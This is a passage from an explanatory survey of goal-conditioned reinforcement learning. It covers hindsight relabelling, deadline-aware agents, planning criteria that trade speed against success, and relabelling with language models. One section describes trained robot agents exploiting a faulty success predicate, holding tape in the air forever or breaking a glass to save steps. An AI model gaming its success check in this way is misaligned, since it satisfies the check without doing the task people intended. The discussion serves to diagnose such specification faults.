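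Their method, GTRL, still joins segments but adds a one-step Q-learning target, which averages over the possible next states. It also reweights replay goals similarly to USHER, but uses the Q-function it is already training instead of an extra network. They report that GTRL had the highest average success rate of the methods they compared on 19 OGBench tasks, some of which had random outcomes.

*Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (2025) builds on distances that allow for random outcomes, such as the one Myers and colleagues derived from occupancies. It uses recordings to learn the best achievable distance, whereas imitation methods effectively use the distance under the policy that produced the recordings. Methods that learn the recorded policy's distance still often beat Q-learning, because Q-learning builds estimates on other estimates and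 their errors accumulate.

A correct distance doesn't measure reliability, and neither does the value it comes from. The teleporter always reaches the goal eventually, and its distance is 6.4. An action that reaches the goal in two steps 95.7 per cent of the time, and otherwise never reaches it, has the same distance. *ChronoSRL* (2026) predicts the arrival time and the occupancy of the goal region separately, but then combines them into a single value.

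### How much this matters for robots

On the standard simulated robot tasks, hindsight bias seems to matter very little. The simulator computes the next state from the current state and the action, so the theorem of Blier and Ollivier roughly applies. Schramm and colleagues found that USHER only matched HER on reaching, pushing and sliding, as expected when there is almost no bias to correct. In their test with a car subject to random disturbances, HER did well at low noise but overestimated its returns more as the noise grew.

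An outcome can also seem random to the agent because the agent can't observe its cause, such as the wind in the throwing task or a slippery patch on a real table. HER would then favour throws or pushes that work only under lucky conditions, even though the physics is deterministic. Simulated benchmarks that give the agent exact positions and velocities largely remove this source of randomness.

Rare failures are harder to detect. If an action causes a crash once in 1,000 attempts, HER with k = 4 and a single goal learns from data in which the action causes a crash about once in 5,000. Even if the agent takes that action in every episode, a test of 500 episodes will probably contain no crash.

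## How can the balance between speed and success be set explicitly?

Even an agent that estimates every risk correctly needs a rule for how much risk to accept to save time. In a discounted objective, the discount factor γ sets this trade-off, although designers often choose γ for other reasons. They can instead set a deadline, a minimum probability of success, or a penalty for failure. The agent may take different routes to the same goal under these rules, so the designer has to decide how bad arriving late is compared with never arriving.

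### Acting on the time left

If a task has a deadline, the natural objective is the probability of reaching the goal before the deadline. The best action can then depend on the time left, so the agent has to observe it.

Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with two rooms. An agent in room A can stay there for a reward of 0 or jump to room B for a reward of 1. It can't leave B, where it loses 1 at every further step. If an episode lasts ten steps, the best plan is to stay in A for nine steps and jump on the tenth. But room A looks the same at every step, so an agent that sees only the room can't learn this plan and does best by staying in A and earning nothing.

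Their remedy is to add the number of remaining steps to the agent's input, making it a *time-aware* agent. This also corrects errors in the value estimates. In a small grid world, they put a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in the opposite one, gave a reward of −1 for each move and 0 for standing still, and ended every episode after three steps. By their formula, ordinary Q-learning would give a cell four moves from the larger reward a value of about 12, although no agent could reach the reward from there in time. The value spreads outwards from cells nearer the reward because the learner's input is the same whether two steps remain or none.

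The ordinary agent therefore set off for rewards it couldn't reach. The time-aware agent went to the nearest reward if it had enough time and otherwise stood still.

Many time limits are not part of the task. A designer may cut episodes short only to give the agent more varied starting points, as Vasan and colleagues did with their resets. The agent should then act as if the limit didn't exist, so the learner adds the discounted value of the last state to its target, as it would in the middle of an episode. Pardo and colleagues call this *partial-episode bootstrapping*. The 2017 HER experiments also did this at the end of an episode. In the grid world, this change made the agent head for the larger reward from every position, which is correct if time is unlimited.

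The two treatments produce different behaviour in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. With a real limit of 300 steps, the time-aware agent learned to throw itself forward just before the end, which gained some distance but would have made it fall if the episode had continued. With partial-episode bootstrapping, an agent trained on episodes of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

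Pardo and colleagues also trained PPO with and without the remaining time as an input on 19 simulated control tasks, nearly all of them 1,000 steps long. Including the time improved performance and stability considerably. At γ = 0.99, the agents without this input often kept up at first and then levelled off. As they improved, they reached the time limit more often, and similar states began to yield very different returns for reasons they couldn't observe. At γ = 1, their performance often collapsed. A lower discount factor partly hides the problem because it shrinks the rewards near the cut-off.

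Time limits matter especially for methods that use a replay buffer, as HER does. The states in which an episode times out change as the agent improves, so old steps in the buffer can become misleading. In another grid world, a larger buffer made learning much slower if the learner treated time limits as real endings, but buffer size made almost no difference with partial-episode bootstrapping.

### The probability of arriving within h steps

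A time-aware agent learns the best behaviour for one deadline. Cumulative accessibility, a method from Naderian and colleagues, takes the deadline as an input, so a user can choose it after training. Its function C\*(s, a, g, h) is the probability of reaching goal g within h steps if the agent takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible in the time left.

If s already satisfies g, the value is 1. If it doesn't and no steps remain, the value is 0. In every other case,

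C\*(s, a, g, h) = E[ max over a′ of C\*(s′, a′, g, h − 1) ]

This is a Bellman equation without a discount. Each action uses up one step, and the agent then faces the same problem with a shorter horizon.

The driving problem described earlier shows how the recursion works. Staying in the queue advances the car with probability 0.5. Overtaking advances it with probability 0.8, crashes it with probability 0.1 and otherwise, by the same assumption as before, leaves it in place. If the car is one slot from the exit with one step left, the driver should overtake, for a success probability of 0.8. With two steps left, staying succeeds at once half the time and otherwise leaves one more chance, for a total of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. Overtaking first gives only 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88. The same steps fill in the rest of this table:

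| Steps left | One slot from the exit | Two slots from the exit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overtake, 0.80 | Cannot arrive, 0 |
| 2 | Stay, 0.90 | Overtake, 0.64 |
| 3 | Stay, 0.95 | Overtake, 0.78 |
| 4 | Stay, 0.98 | Stay, 0.87 |

For the full problem, with nine slots and 15 steps, the recursion gives a success probability of 0.60. Always overtaking gives 0.35. A driver who decides in advance at which positions to overtake can reach about 0.43. Most of the improvement comes from staying in the queue while there is time to spare and overtaking only when there isn't. Pardo and colleagues' time-aware agent learned to adapt this way, while agents that couldn't observe the time settled on fixed strategies that differed between training runs.

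The best success probability never falls as h grows. With h + 1 steps, the agent can follow the best h-step policy and then take any action. The extra step can add successes but can't undo any, so the best policy for h + 1 steps is at least as good.

This doesn't hold for every policy. An agent one step from its goal does worse with more time if its policy moves towards the goal when one time step remains but away from it when two remain. Naderian and colleagues built the rule into the network for a simulated driving task, so that its estimates couldn't fall as h grew, and the success rate dropped below 50 per cent.

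### Training and choosing a horizon

To train the network, the learner takes a recorded step from s to s′ and computes a target y, which is the network's best estimate from s′ with h − 1 steps left. It then minimises the cross-entropy loss

−[ y · log C + (1 − y) · log(1 − C) ]

where C is the current estimate. This loss suits probabilities, since it grows without limit if the network is certain and wrong.

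Naderian and colleagues give another reason for using this loss. The target comes from a single random next state, and averaging this loss over next states gives the same result as using the average target. Averaging the squared error adds a term for the spread of the targets. This difference seems to matter little when the learner holds the targets fixed during an update, as is usual, because the extra term then doesn't depend on the network being trained, and both losses push the network towards the average target.

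When outcomes are deterministic, the method picks relabelled goals from later in the same attempt, as HER does. When outcomes are random, this would cause hindsight bias, so the method picks goals independently of the attempt, from those that might be reachable in h steps. It also sets the target to 0 if the goal is too far from s′ to reach in time. A designer has to supply a rough measure of distance for both changes.

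A hard deadline can make the right action much easier to identify. In the earlier example, where a wrong move turns a 5-step trip into a 7-step one, the Q-values differed by only 0.019. With a deadline of h = 5 steps, the right move has a value of 1 and the wrong one 0, so even a poor estimate is enough to tell them apart. This advantage depends on h, because with h = 7 both moves have a value of 1 and the agent gains nothing by taking the shorter trip.

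Naderian and colleagues use a safety threshold α between 0 and 1 to choose the horizon. The agent finds the highest success probability it could achieve at any horizon under consideration, then picks the shortest horizon whose success probability is at least α times that maximum.

In the earlier two-route example, the fast route succeeds 80 per cent of the time in 10 steps and the slow one always succeeds in 40. The best success probability is therefore 0 for horizons below 10 steps, 0.8 from 10 to 39, and 1 from 40 onwards. The rule picks 40 steps and the slow route when α = 0.9, but 10 steps and the fast route when α = 0.75. Unlike γ, the threshold does not depend on how much time the fast route saves. At α = 0.75 the agent would take the fast route even if it saved only one step, and at α = 0.9 it would take the slow route even if it were hundreds of steps longer, provided that the range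 of horizons is long enough.

The threshold also gives a weaker guarantee than it appears to, because the agent recalculates the horizon in every state. Suppose a trip has three forks in a row, each with a shortcut that works 92 per cent of the time. With α = 0.9, the agent can accept one shortcut but not two, which would lower the success probability to 85 per cent. But after one shortcut succeeds, the agent recalculates and can accept another. It could end up taking all three, with a success rate of 78 per cent. A user can avoid this by choosing h once at the start and letting it count down.

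### Frozen lake and three harder tasks

Naderian and colleagues tested the trade-off on a frozen lake, a grid of 7 by 5 squares with two long holes. The agent has an 80 per cent chance of moving in the direction it chooses and a 10 per cent chance of slipping to each side. Falling into a hole ends the attempt.

With h = 6, the minimum needed to reach the goal, the trained agent took the direct path and risked falling into a hole, while with h = 24 it went around the holes. HER and GCSL, which imitates relabelled attempts, each learned a single path, and GCSL learned the risky one.

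This shows that one network can hold both policies, but the evidence is limited to plots of each agent's most likely path and doesn't include success rates at different horizons. Naderian and colleagues report that their method didn't always find the safe path at large h, and they suspect this was because the agent was more likely to explore the direct one.

They compared success rates and path lengths on three harder tasks:

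- **Dubins' car.** A car that can turn by at most 10 degrees per step has to drive around walls to a given position, forwards or in reverse.
- **Pick-and-place.** A robot arm lifts a block to a target.
- **Pen manipulation.** A robot hand turns a pen to a random position and orientation.

The results are averages over five training runs, and the path lengths count only successful attempts:

| Task | Method | Success rate | Path length in steps |
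|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins' car | Cumulative accessibility | 86.2% | 16.5 |
| | GCSL | 79.7% | 32.6 |
| | HER | 51.3% | 20.1 |
| Pick-and-place | Cumulative accessibility | 99.3% | 8.5 |
| | HER | 98.3% | 8.9 |
| Pen manipulation | Cumulative accessibility | 39.8% | 7.7 |
| | HER | 22.0% | 15.0 |

On pick-and-place, the differences are small, and those in success rate are within the variation between runs. On the other two tasks, cumulative accessibility succeeded more often than HER and found shorter paths. Dubins' car is deterministic, so the agent has no risks to weigh. The improvement there more likely comes from values that are easier to learn, as the example with 5 and 7 steps suggests.

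The function also indicates whether a goal is within reach. A policy alone can't do this, since it outputs an action even for an impossible goal. In a version of the car task without walls and with a wider turning circle, the estimated reachable area was shaped like a dumb-bell, as expected for a car that can go far forwards or backwards but hardly sideways. An operator could use this estimate to reject a request before the robot moves.

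### Making γ an input

One could also train a network that takes γ as an input, so that the user can pick its value after training. Naderian and colleagues derived the recursion for this version, in which the network estimates the average of γ raised to the arrival time. They expected it to share Q-learning's weakness of small gaps between good and bad actions. They also argued that an operator can interpret a deadline more easily than a discount factor.

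On Dubins' car, the γ-conditioned version succeeded 30 per cent of the time, against 86 per cent for cumulative accessibility. The γ-conditioned version reached 86 per cent of the easy goals but 2 per cent of the hard ones. Its successful paths were shorter on average, at 7.9 steps, but this average excludes nearly all the distant goals because it rarely reached them.

The comparison put the discounted version at a disadvantage, because training drew γ uniformly from 0 to 1. Half of the draws were below 0.5, where a goal 20 steps away has a value of at most about one in a million. Only one draw in a hundred was above 0.99. The result shows that this range of discount factors works badly, but a range closer to 1 might do much better.

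Naderian and colleagues also tried estimating the probability of arriving in exactly h steps. This probability can fluctuate wildly as h changes. On a chequerboard, an agent that moves one square at a time can reach a square of the opposite colour only in an odd number of steps, so the probability drops to zero at every even h. This version also did worse than cumulative accessibility on Dubins' car.

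### Putting a price on failure

Researchers in automated planning, who usually assume that the probabilities of all outcomes are known, have proposed several other objectives. They typically give each action a cost and look for the policy with the lowest expected total cost. Here each step has a cost of 1, so the total is the time taken.

Like the undiscounted reward of −1 per step, this criterion can't rank two policies if both might get permanently stuck. If other policies never get stuck, it rejects any policy that might, even if that policy rarely fails.

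Kolobov and colleagues propose separate criteria for problems where the penalty for failure is finite and problems where it is infinite. Someone who might miss a concert because of a tight flight connection can put a price on the loss, such as the cost of the ticket. Someone climbing Mount Everest may regard death as infinitely bad.

For the concert, the agent incurs a *finite penalty* D if it fails. If the penalty applies only at dead ends, a state from which the goal is reachable can have a higher cost than a dead end. Suppose that D is 100 and an action costing 1.01 reaches the goal with probability 0.01 and otherwise leads to a dead end. The expected cost of trying is 1.01 + 0.99 × 100 = 100.01, while the cost of a dead end is 100. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent give up in any state and incur D, which caps the cost of every state at D. They call this class of problems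 fSSPUDE.

For Everest, the agent chooses the policy with the highest probability of success. If policies tie, it chooses the one with the lowest average cost over successful attempts. Kolobov and colleagues call this class iSSPUDE. A later variant, *minimum cost given maximum probability*, also puts success first but includes the cost of failed attempts in the average. Suppose two plans both succeed 99 per cent of the time. The first takes 40 steps when it succeeds and 5 when it fails, and the second takes 39 steps when it succeeds and 500 when it fails. Under iSSPUDE, the agent chooses the second plan because 39 is less than 40. Under the variant, it chooses the first, which takes 39.7 steps on average, against 43.6 for the second.

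Kolobov and colleagues proved that a large enough penalty for failure gives the same policies as putting success first. With a smaller penalty, policies that differ greatly in reliability can have the same expected cost. In their example, one action costs 1 and reaches the goal half the time, while another costs 3 and always reaches it. If the penalty D is 4, the first action's expected cost is 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, the same as the second's.

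They know of no principled way to choose a sufficiently large D, because the threshold depends on the task, but they found it easy to guess one in practice. On 21 benchmark problems, D = 500 gave policies that were also optimal when success takes priority over speed, and this method was at least ten times faster.

### A fixed reward for success

Putting success first can require a lot of effort for a tiny gain in reliability. *GUBS* (Freire and Delgado, 2017) gives the example of a person who wants to cross a river. A bridge 10,000 metres upstream is perfectly safe. The person could also swim, at the risk of being swept over a waterfall, but the risk shrinks the further upstream they start. If success always comes first, they have to walk all the way to the bridge, even if the risk of swimming becomes negligible long before that.

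Their criterion assigns each attempt a utility u(cost), which falls as the cost rises but stays within fixed limits. It then adds a constant K if the attempt reaches the goal:

value of a policy = E[u(cost)] + K · (probability of success)

If K is larger than the whole range of u, any successful attempt is better than any failed one. Choosing between policies can still involve a compromise between speed and success, because the choice depends on averages over many attempts.

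Freire and Delgado proved a limit on this compromise. If the range of u is 1, the agent can prefer a less reliable policy only if that policy's success probability is more than K/(1 + K) times that of the more reliable one. This fraction is one half for K = 1, 0.9 for K = 9 and 0.99 for K = 99. A designer can therefore choose K without knowing the task. No value of γ below 1 gives such a guarantee. At γ = 0.99, an agent prefers a 1 in 20,000 chance of immediate success to certain success after 1,000 steps.

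In their experiments, Freire and Delgado used an exponential utility, u = e^(−λ · cost). If every step costs 1 and failed attempts go on forever, this is γ^T with γ = e^(−λ), so the criterion becomes

E[γ^T] + K · (probability of success)

The first term is the discounted objective from before, and the second adds a reward for success that doesn't shrink with time. With K = 0, the criterion reduces to ordinary discounting.

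To compare all these rules, suppose that a fast route succeeds 80 per cent of the time in 10 steps and a careful one succeeds 99 per cent of the time in 40. A failure leaves the agent stuck for good at the step when it would otherwise have arrived. For the finite penalty, the process stops there and the agent pays D. The scores are as follows:

| Criterion | Fast route | Careful route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
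| Expected cost | infinite | infinite | none |
| Discounted success, γ = 0.99 | 0.724 | 0.662 | fast |
| Success within 30 steps | 0.80 | 0 | fast |
| Success within 50 steps | 0.80 | 0.99 | careful |
| Shortest acceptable horizon, α = 0.9 | too unreliable | 40 steps | careful |
| Expected cost with penalty D = 100 | 30 | 41 | fast |
| Expected cost with penalty D = 500 | 110 | 45 | careful |
| Success first, then cost | 0.80 | 0.99 | careful |
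| GUBS, γ = 0.99 and K = 1 | 1.52 | 1.65 | careful |

With the finite penalty, the agent takes the careful route if D exceeds about 158, and gives up without trying either route if D is below 12.5. With GUBS, it takes the careful route if K exceeds about 0.32.

GUBS and the success-first rule agree on this pair, but they differ when the gain in reliability is small and the delay is long. In an example from Freire and Delgado, one policy succeeds 90 per cent of the time at a cost of 1,000, and another succeeds 89 per cent of the time at a cost of 1. The success-first rule selects the first policy. GUBS with γ = 0.99 and K = 1 selects the second, as it would for any K up to about 88.

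A GUBS agent also has to track its accumulated cost. If K is 0.2 and the agent reaches the fork between the two routes at the start, the fast route scores 0.88 and the careful one 0.86. If it reaches the same fork after 100 steps, the discounted part has shrunk to about a third, and the careful route scores higher, at 0.44 against 0.42. The agent becomes more careful as time passes because further delay lowers the score less and less. An agent with a deadline may instead take more risks as its time runs out.

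This dependence on the past makes the best policy harder to compute and store. *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability* shows that the policy still has a finite description if the utility is exponential. Polar, Delgado and Freire, in *Reinforcement Learning with Utility-Based Semantic for Goals*, adapted Q-learning to GUBS for cases where the probabilities are unknown. One of their algorithms keeps a table entry for each combination of state, action and accumulated cost. After every step, it updates the entries for all possible accumulated costs, much as Kaelbling's algorithm updated all goals. The table limits this approach to small problems.

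Freire and Delgado compared their GUBS criterion with discounting and finite penalties on a river 5 squares wide and 100 long, using three strengths of current. They plotted each criterion's success probability against the average cost of reaching the goal. With the two weaker currents, the three criteria offered similar trade-offs. With the strongest current, GUBS gave a lower success probability for the same cost, although a smaller λ reduced the gap.

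They attribute the gap to risk aversion in the utility function. However, an exponential utility of this kind is convex in the cost, like γ^T in the arrival time, so it favours variable costs over predictable ones. This preference could also explain the higher average cost. Either way, the advantage of GUBS in this experiment is how a designer can choose its settings, since the other criteria could produce policies at least as good.

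All these criteria rely on the success probability, which can be wrong if the model leaves out a cause of failure. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (Grover, Zubia et al., 2026) therefore measures how many unexpected disturbances a strategy can survive. In its example, a drone can fly close to some trees or keep its distance. Both paths reach the target if nothing goes wrong, but a single gust of wind could make the drone fail on the path near the trees. The designer sets a minimum success probability, and the method looks for the strategy that can withstand the most disturbances before its success probability falls below that minimum. This requires an explicit model of the task, which agents trained with HER or contrastive RL don't have.

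### What benchmarks measure

Researchers usually judge goal-reaching agents by how often they succeed within a time limit. This score gives an arrival at any step up to the limit a weight of 1 and a later arrival a weight of 0. Most of the agents learn from an objective that gives an arrival at step T a weight of γ^T. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 1,000 steps, the two compare like this:

| Arrival step | Weight in the benchmark score | Weight in training |
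|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.366 |
| 500 | 1 | 0.0066 |
| 900 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 1,100 | 0 | 0.00002 |

A plan with a 2 per cent chance of success at step 100 has a training value of 0.0073, while a plan that is certain to succeed at step 500 has a value of 0.0066. An agent that maximised its training objective perfectly would therefore choose the first plan and score 2 per cent on the benchmark instead of 100 per cent.

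OGBench ranks methods by success rate, but two of the methods it compares, contrastive RL and GCIVL, learn discounted values. In its deterministic mazes, the quickest route should be best under both objectives, since it also leaves the most time before the limit. In its teleport mazes, where a black hole may lead to a dead end, the discount factor γ affects whether the risk is worth taking, while the success rate depends only on whether the agent arrives in time. A low success rate there could mean that the agent learned poorly, or that it correctly maximised discounted value instead of success rate.

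The same mismatch exists outside goal-reaching tasks. Pardo and colleagues trained agents with γ = 0.99 on control tasks of 1,000 steps but compared them by their undiscounted total reward. At the start of a training episode, this discount gave a reward at the last step a weight of about 0.00004. Agents could also train with γ = 1, but only the time-aware agents, which received the remaining time as input, did so reliably. A designer who raises γ to match the benchmark may therefore also have to give the agent this input.

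Naderian and colleagues also report the average path length, which gives some information about speed. But the average covers only successful attempts, so a method can improve it by failing at distant goals, as the γ-conditioned version did on Dubins' car. Plotting the share of attempts that have succeeded by each step would avoid this problem. A reader could then use the curve to work out the success rate for any deadline up to the limit and, if the curve has levelled off by then, estimate the discounted score for any γ.

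## Which specification problems remain when the reward only reports success?

A reward given only for success has no shaping terms that an agent could maximise instead of doing the task, but somebody still has to write the goal predicate, choose its tolerance and, for hindsight relabelling, supply the mapping m from states to goals. Relabelling can't correct a mistake in the predicate, because it computes rewards with the same predicate.

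### What the designer still has to write

A goal predicate is usually easier to get right than a shaped reward. Before any training, a designer can collect a few hundred states, ask a person which ones count as success, and compare those labels with the predicate's output. The designer can't check the size of a grasping bonus this way, because its effect shows only in the trained agent's behaviour. Anyone who uses a shaped reward also needs a predicate to find out whether the agent succeeded.

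When there are few attempts, a person can judge success instead of a program. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* trained a real robot arm for 160 attempts, with a person supplying the pass/fail reward. HER can't rely on people in this way, because it recomputes the reward for every relabelled step.

The tolerance is part of the specification too. Suppose a robot's pushes leave the box normally distributed around the mark, with a standard deviation of 5 cm in each direction. The chance that the box ends within r centimetres of the mark is 1 − e^(−r²/50). The same robot succeeds almost always with a tolerance of 20 cm, 62 per cent of the time with 7 cm, and 8 per cent with 2 cm. With the 7 cm tolerance, the robot earns no extra reward for moving the box from 6 cm away to the centre, except that doing so leaves a margin against later disturbances. That tolerance is too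 loose if another machine then has to fit a lid on the box.

A small tolerance makes accidental successes rarer, so a designer may loosen it just to get learning started. The tolerance then serves partly to guide learning, and the success predicate no longer describes exactly what the designer wants.

*Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* argues that goal-conditioned learning doesn't by itself remove the reward-specification problem, since it often still needs a reward or distance function to measure how close the agent came to the goal. A hand-written distance function may work for one kind of input and fail for another. For example, if a robot senses its surroundings with a laser scanner, the difference between two scans is a poor measure of how far the robot has to travel.

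The method in that paper instead learns a similarity function, which treats two states as similar if they tend to occur close together in the agent's own attempts. This removes the hand-written distance, but closeness in time isn't always what a designer cares about. For example, a glass at the edge of a table and the same glass in mid-fall may be one step apart.

### When the predicate holds for the wrong state

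Suppose a robot has to place a roll of tape on a mark, and a ceiling camera measures only the tape's horizontal position. The robot receives the full reward whenever the tape is within 5 cm of the mark horizontally, even if the gripper is still holding it above the mark. Letting go can't increase the reward and could lower it, since the tape might roll away, so the best policy is to hold on to the tape forever.

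More training makes the agent better at this. Relabelling makes the problem worse, because it turns every recorded state in which the arm carries the tape over the table into an example of a successful placement at the spot below.

With a shaped reward, an engineer can often spot such a failure because the reward rises while the success rate doesn't. Here the success rate comes from the faulty predicate, so it would be 100 per cent. Somebody has to find the fault by other means, such as watching a sample of the apparent successes. The designer can then add conditions on the tape's height and the gripper, though other unintended states may still pass.

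### Damage on the way to the goal

A predicate that tests only the box's position returns the same value whether or not the robot broke something while pushing it. Suppose the direct path takes 20 steps and knocks over a glass, while a path around the glass takes 25. At γ = 0.98, the direct path scores 0.668 and the detour 0.603, so the agent breaks the glass. Without a discount, the two paths would score the same.

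The designer could subtract a penalty for breaking the glass. The discounted penalty would have to exceed 0.064 to change the agent's choice here, or 0.37 if the detour took 60 steps. A penalty that works in one room may therefore be too small in another.

Alternatively, the designer could make an upright glass part of the goal. Breaking the glass then counts as failing the task, so the agent will take a detour of any length rather than break it for certain. But to save five steps, it would still accept up to a 9.6 per cent chance of breaking the glass, the same risk it would accept for any other way of failing.

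This condition also affects relabelling. If every goal requires an upright glass, a state with a broken glass satisfies no goal, so the mapping m can't return one and the attempt can only be used as a failure. If goals can differ on whether the glass is broken, relabelling makes the attempt a correct example of reaching "box here, glass broken". This does no harm as long as nobody asks for that outcome.

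Some kinds of damage leave no trace in the final state. A robot may bump into a person and then finish its task normally. To rule this out, the designer has to add a record to the state, such as a number that changes from 0 to 1 at the first collision, and write the predicate so that it requires this number to still be 0. The robot also needs a sensor that can detect the collision.

A distance term doesn't depend on the glass either, so none of this favours shaped rewards. With either kind of reward, someone has to think of the glass beforehand.

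### When the goal contains irrelevant detail

One way to protect the glass without mentioning it is to make the whole state the goal, so that the target includes the glass in its original place. But the target then also includes many details that don't matter. In the OGBench manipulation tasks, a state includes the arm's joint positions, the gripper and various velocities. An agent that puts a cube in the right place still misses a full-state goal if its arm is in a different pose.

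Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026), in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, relabel attempts with sets of states. An agent that reaches a state has also reached every set that contains it, so a single recorded state can count as a success for many goals, such as "cube here", "gripper here" and "cube here at this angle".

Their method, GS-HER, describes a goal with a reference state g and a *query* q. The query is a list of zeros and ones that marks which of the numbers in the state count. If n of them count, the distance from state s to the goal is

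d(s, g, q) = (1/n) · sum of qᵢ(sᵢ − gᵢ)²

and the predicate holds if d is no larger than a tolerance ε. With every qᵢ equal to 1, this is the full-state goal again.

During training, the program picks a reference state as usual and then a random query, which may cover all the numbers, a random selection of them or a block of neighbouring ones. The network receives the query as an input, and the program hides the numbers outside the query from the part of the input that compares state and goal. The learning algorithm stays the same. After training, a user can change the definition of success by changing the query.

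Vélez García and colleagues tested this with five algorithms that learn only from recorded data. They compared it with full-state goals and with a fixed goal containing only the numbers in the official success test. The table gives success rates in per cent. GCIQL is related to GCIVL but also estimates the value of individual actions.

| Tasks and learner | Full-state goals | GS-HER | Fixed task goal |
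|---|---|---|---|
| Five manipulation tasks, average of all learners | 24.5 | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| Two mazes with a moving point, average of all learners | 47.2 | 47.5 | 47.6 |
| Maze with a four-legged robot, GCIVL | 82 | 54 | 91 |
| Maze with a four-legged robot, GCIQL | 61 | 30 | 65 |
| Maze with a four-legged robot, contrastive RL | 21 | 28 | 94 |

On the manipulation tasks, GS-HER achieved most of the improvement a designer could get by choosing the relevant numbers in advance. The point mazes served as a control because the point's state contains only the numbers that define the goal.

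The results for the four-legged robot are less encouraging. Many of the numbers in its state describe its legs, but the goal concerns only its location. GS-HER considerably lowered the success rate of two learners, and it improved contrastive RL much less than the fixed goal did. One possible reason is that random queries rarely single out the location, so the network uses most of its capacity on goals that nobody will request. Vélez García and colleagues acknowledge that training on many queries at once may cause interference.

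They also tested one trained network on several goals in a task with a single cube. It always moved the cube to the target position, and it did much better than the network with full-state goals when the target was in the air or concerned only the gripper. Matching the cube's position and orientation together remained difficult.

Because d is an average, it can stay small when one number has a large error and the others have small ones. With the same ε for every query, one number out of 20 could be off by about 4.5 times as much as if it were the only one that counted. The method allows a different ε for each query, but then the designer has to choose them.

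A query also omits both the details that don't matter and those the user takes for granted, without showing which are which. A user who asks only for the cube's position may not care about the arm's final pose but would still object to a broken glass, which the agent can break if the query doesn't mention it. GS-HER lets the user state this difference but doesn't infer it.

### Tasks that are not goals to be reached

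For some tasks, no state counts as having finished:

- **Ongoing tasks.** A guard robot has to keep moving between several rooms, so standing in any one of them is a failure.
- **Tasks with no upper limit.** A running robot should get as far as it can in the time it has.
- **Tasks that concern manner.** A robot should carry a tray smoothly, or use little energy.
- **Tasks that concern order.** A delivery robot must visit the pharmacy before the ward.

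A designer can turn some of these into goals by adding a memory to the state. For the delivery robot, the state can record whether the robot has been to the pharmacy, and the goal is to be at the ward with that record set. Hindsight relabelling then works as usual. The state could also record the tray's largest tilt so far.

Other conversions change the task. An agent whose goal is to run at least 10 metres has no reason to run 11, and a guard whose goal is to complete 20 patrols has no reason to start another. An ordinary reward per metre or per visit describes these tasks better. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* similarly covers abstract goals, rules about the order and timing of events, and long missions only if somebody can translate them into observable states, waypoints or properties that a program can check.

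Matthews and colleagues give washing up and folding laundry as examples of household tasks where many different states count as success, so no single target state represents the task. Their game, Craftax, also generates a new world for every episode, so asking the agent to return to an exact state would be pointless.

They therefore wrote their 512 goals as conditions that a program can check from one observation, such as having a certain tool or standing next to a certain creature. This is practical in a game that reports the player's inventory as numbers, but a dishwashing robot would need a program that recognises a clean plate.

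### Goals in ordinary language

People would often rather say what they want than write a predicate. For goals stated as sentences, no exact mapping m exists, so several recent methods give the job to a large pretrained model, in roughly these steps:

1. The agent receives an instruction and attempts it.
2. The labelling model reads or watches the record and names a task that the attempt accomplished.
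3. The program discards the attempt if it accomplished nothing useful.
4. The agent trains on the attempt with the new instruction in place of the old one.

In HER, the replay goal is satisfied by construction. Here it is satisfied only if the model described the attempt correctly.

*Spinning Straw into Gold* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls its version hindsight supervised learning. The main test is ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. In one example, the agent is told to cool a cup and put it in a cabinet, but it puts a mug on the fridge instead. The labelling model reads the whole record of the attempt and labels it "put a mug on a fridge". It lists every goal the agent achieved along the way, even if the agent also completed its original task.

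The labelling model then marks each action as relevant or irrelevant to the new goal, and the agent learns to imitate only the relevant ones. Easy goals would otherwise dominate the data, so the program samples each example with the weight

weight = (n / T)^0.8 · n

where n is the number of relevant actions and T is the total number. An attempt with ten relevant actions out of twenty has a weight of about 5.7, and one with two out of two has a weight of 2.

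The agent and the labeller were language models with 1 billion and 70 billion parameters respectively. In rooms that the agent had not seen in training, imitating the supplied demonstrations gave a success rate of 78.4 per cent, and adding hindsight labels raised it to 97.8. With 800 demonstrations instead of more than 3,200, the rates were 55.2 and 83.6. The gains were much smaller on a crafting game (from 70.0 to 75.1 per cent) and a simulated shop (from a score of 63.8 to 67.0), where an agent has fewer chances to accidentally accomplish a task other than the one it was given.

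Relabelling only the final outcome of failed attempts, as HER's simplest version does, gave 70.2 per cent in the unseen rooms, which is worse than using no hindsight labels. Li and colleagues note that an agent trained on more demonstrations fails less often, so this version has fewer attempts to relabel.

Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, applies relabelling to agents that use websites and software tools. Suppose an agent must find a supplier below a certain price. It compares seven suppliers, and the best one is slightly too expensive. The attempt fails, but it is a sound comparison of suppliers and can serve as an example of that task. The method has four stages:

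1. Classify the failure, and discard attempts with serious reasoning errors or no usable results.
2. List the facts and results that the record supports.
3. Have one model write a request that these results satisfy, and have a different model check it.
4. Convert the accepted pairs into training data.

Part of the training data labels the recorded actions as a better fit for the new request than for the original one, so the original failure still provides some information.

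A 7-billion-parameter model was tested on 200 web tasks not used in data collection. It succeeded 8.2 per cent of the time before training, 17.8 per cent after training on successful attempts, and 26.5 per cent when relabelled failures were added to the training data. The corresponding rates for GPT-4o were 13.7, 22.3 and 29.9 per cent. Relabelling 3,000 failed attempts cost about three dollars.

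For robots, the labeller has to work from video. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* builds on GRPO, an algorithm that runs a group of attempts at the same instruction and rewards those that scored above the group's average. If all eight attempts in a group fail, they provide no training signal.

The method relabels a group if fewer than 80 per cent of its attempts succeeded. Thresholds of 50 and 10 per cent worked less well because they left more failures unused. The labelling model receives a recording of one of the group's failures and a list of the objects in the scene. It must output "Nothing" unless the gripper visibly touched an object, in which case it writes a short instruction for what the robot did. A separate query then scores all eight attempts against that instruction, with 1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.5 for uncertain cases. GRPO can now compare the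 attempts, because some may have accomplished the new task and others not.

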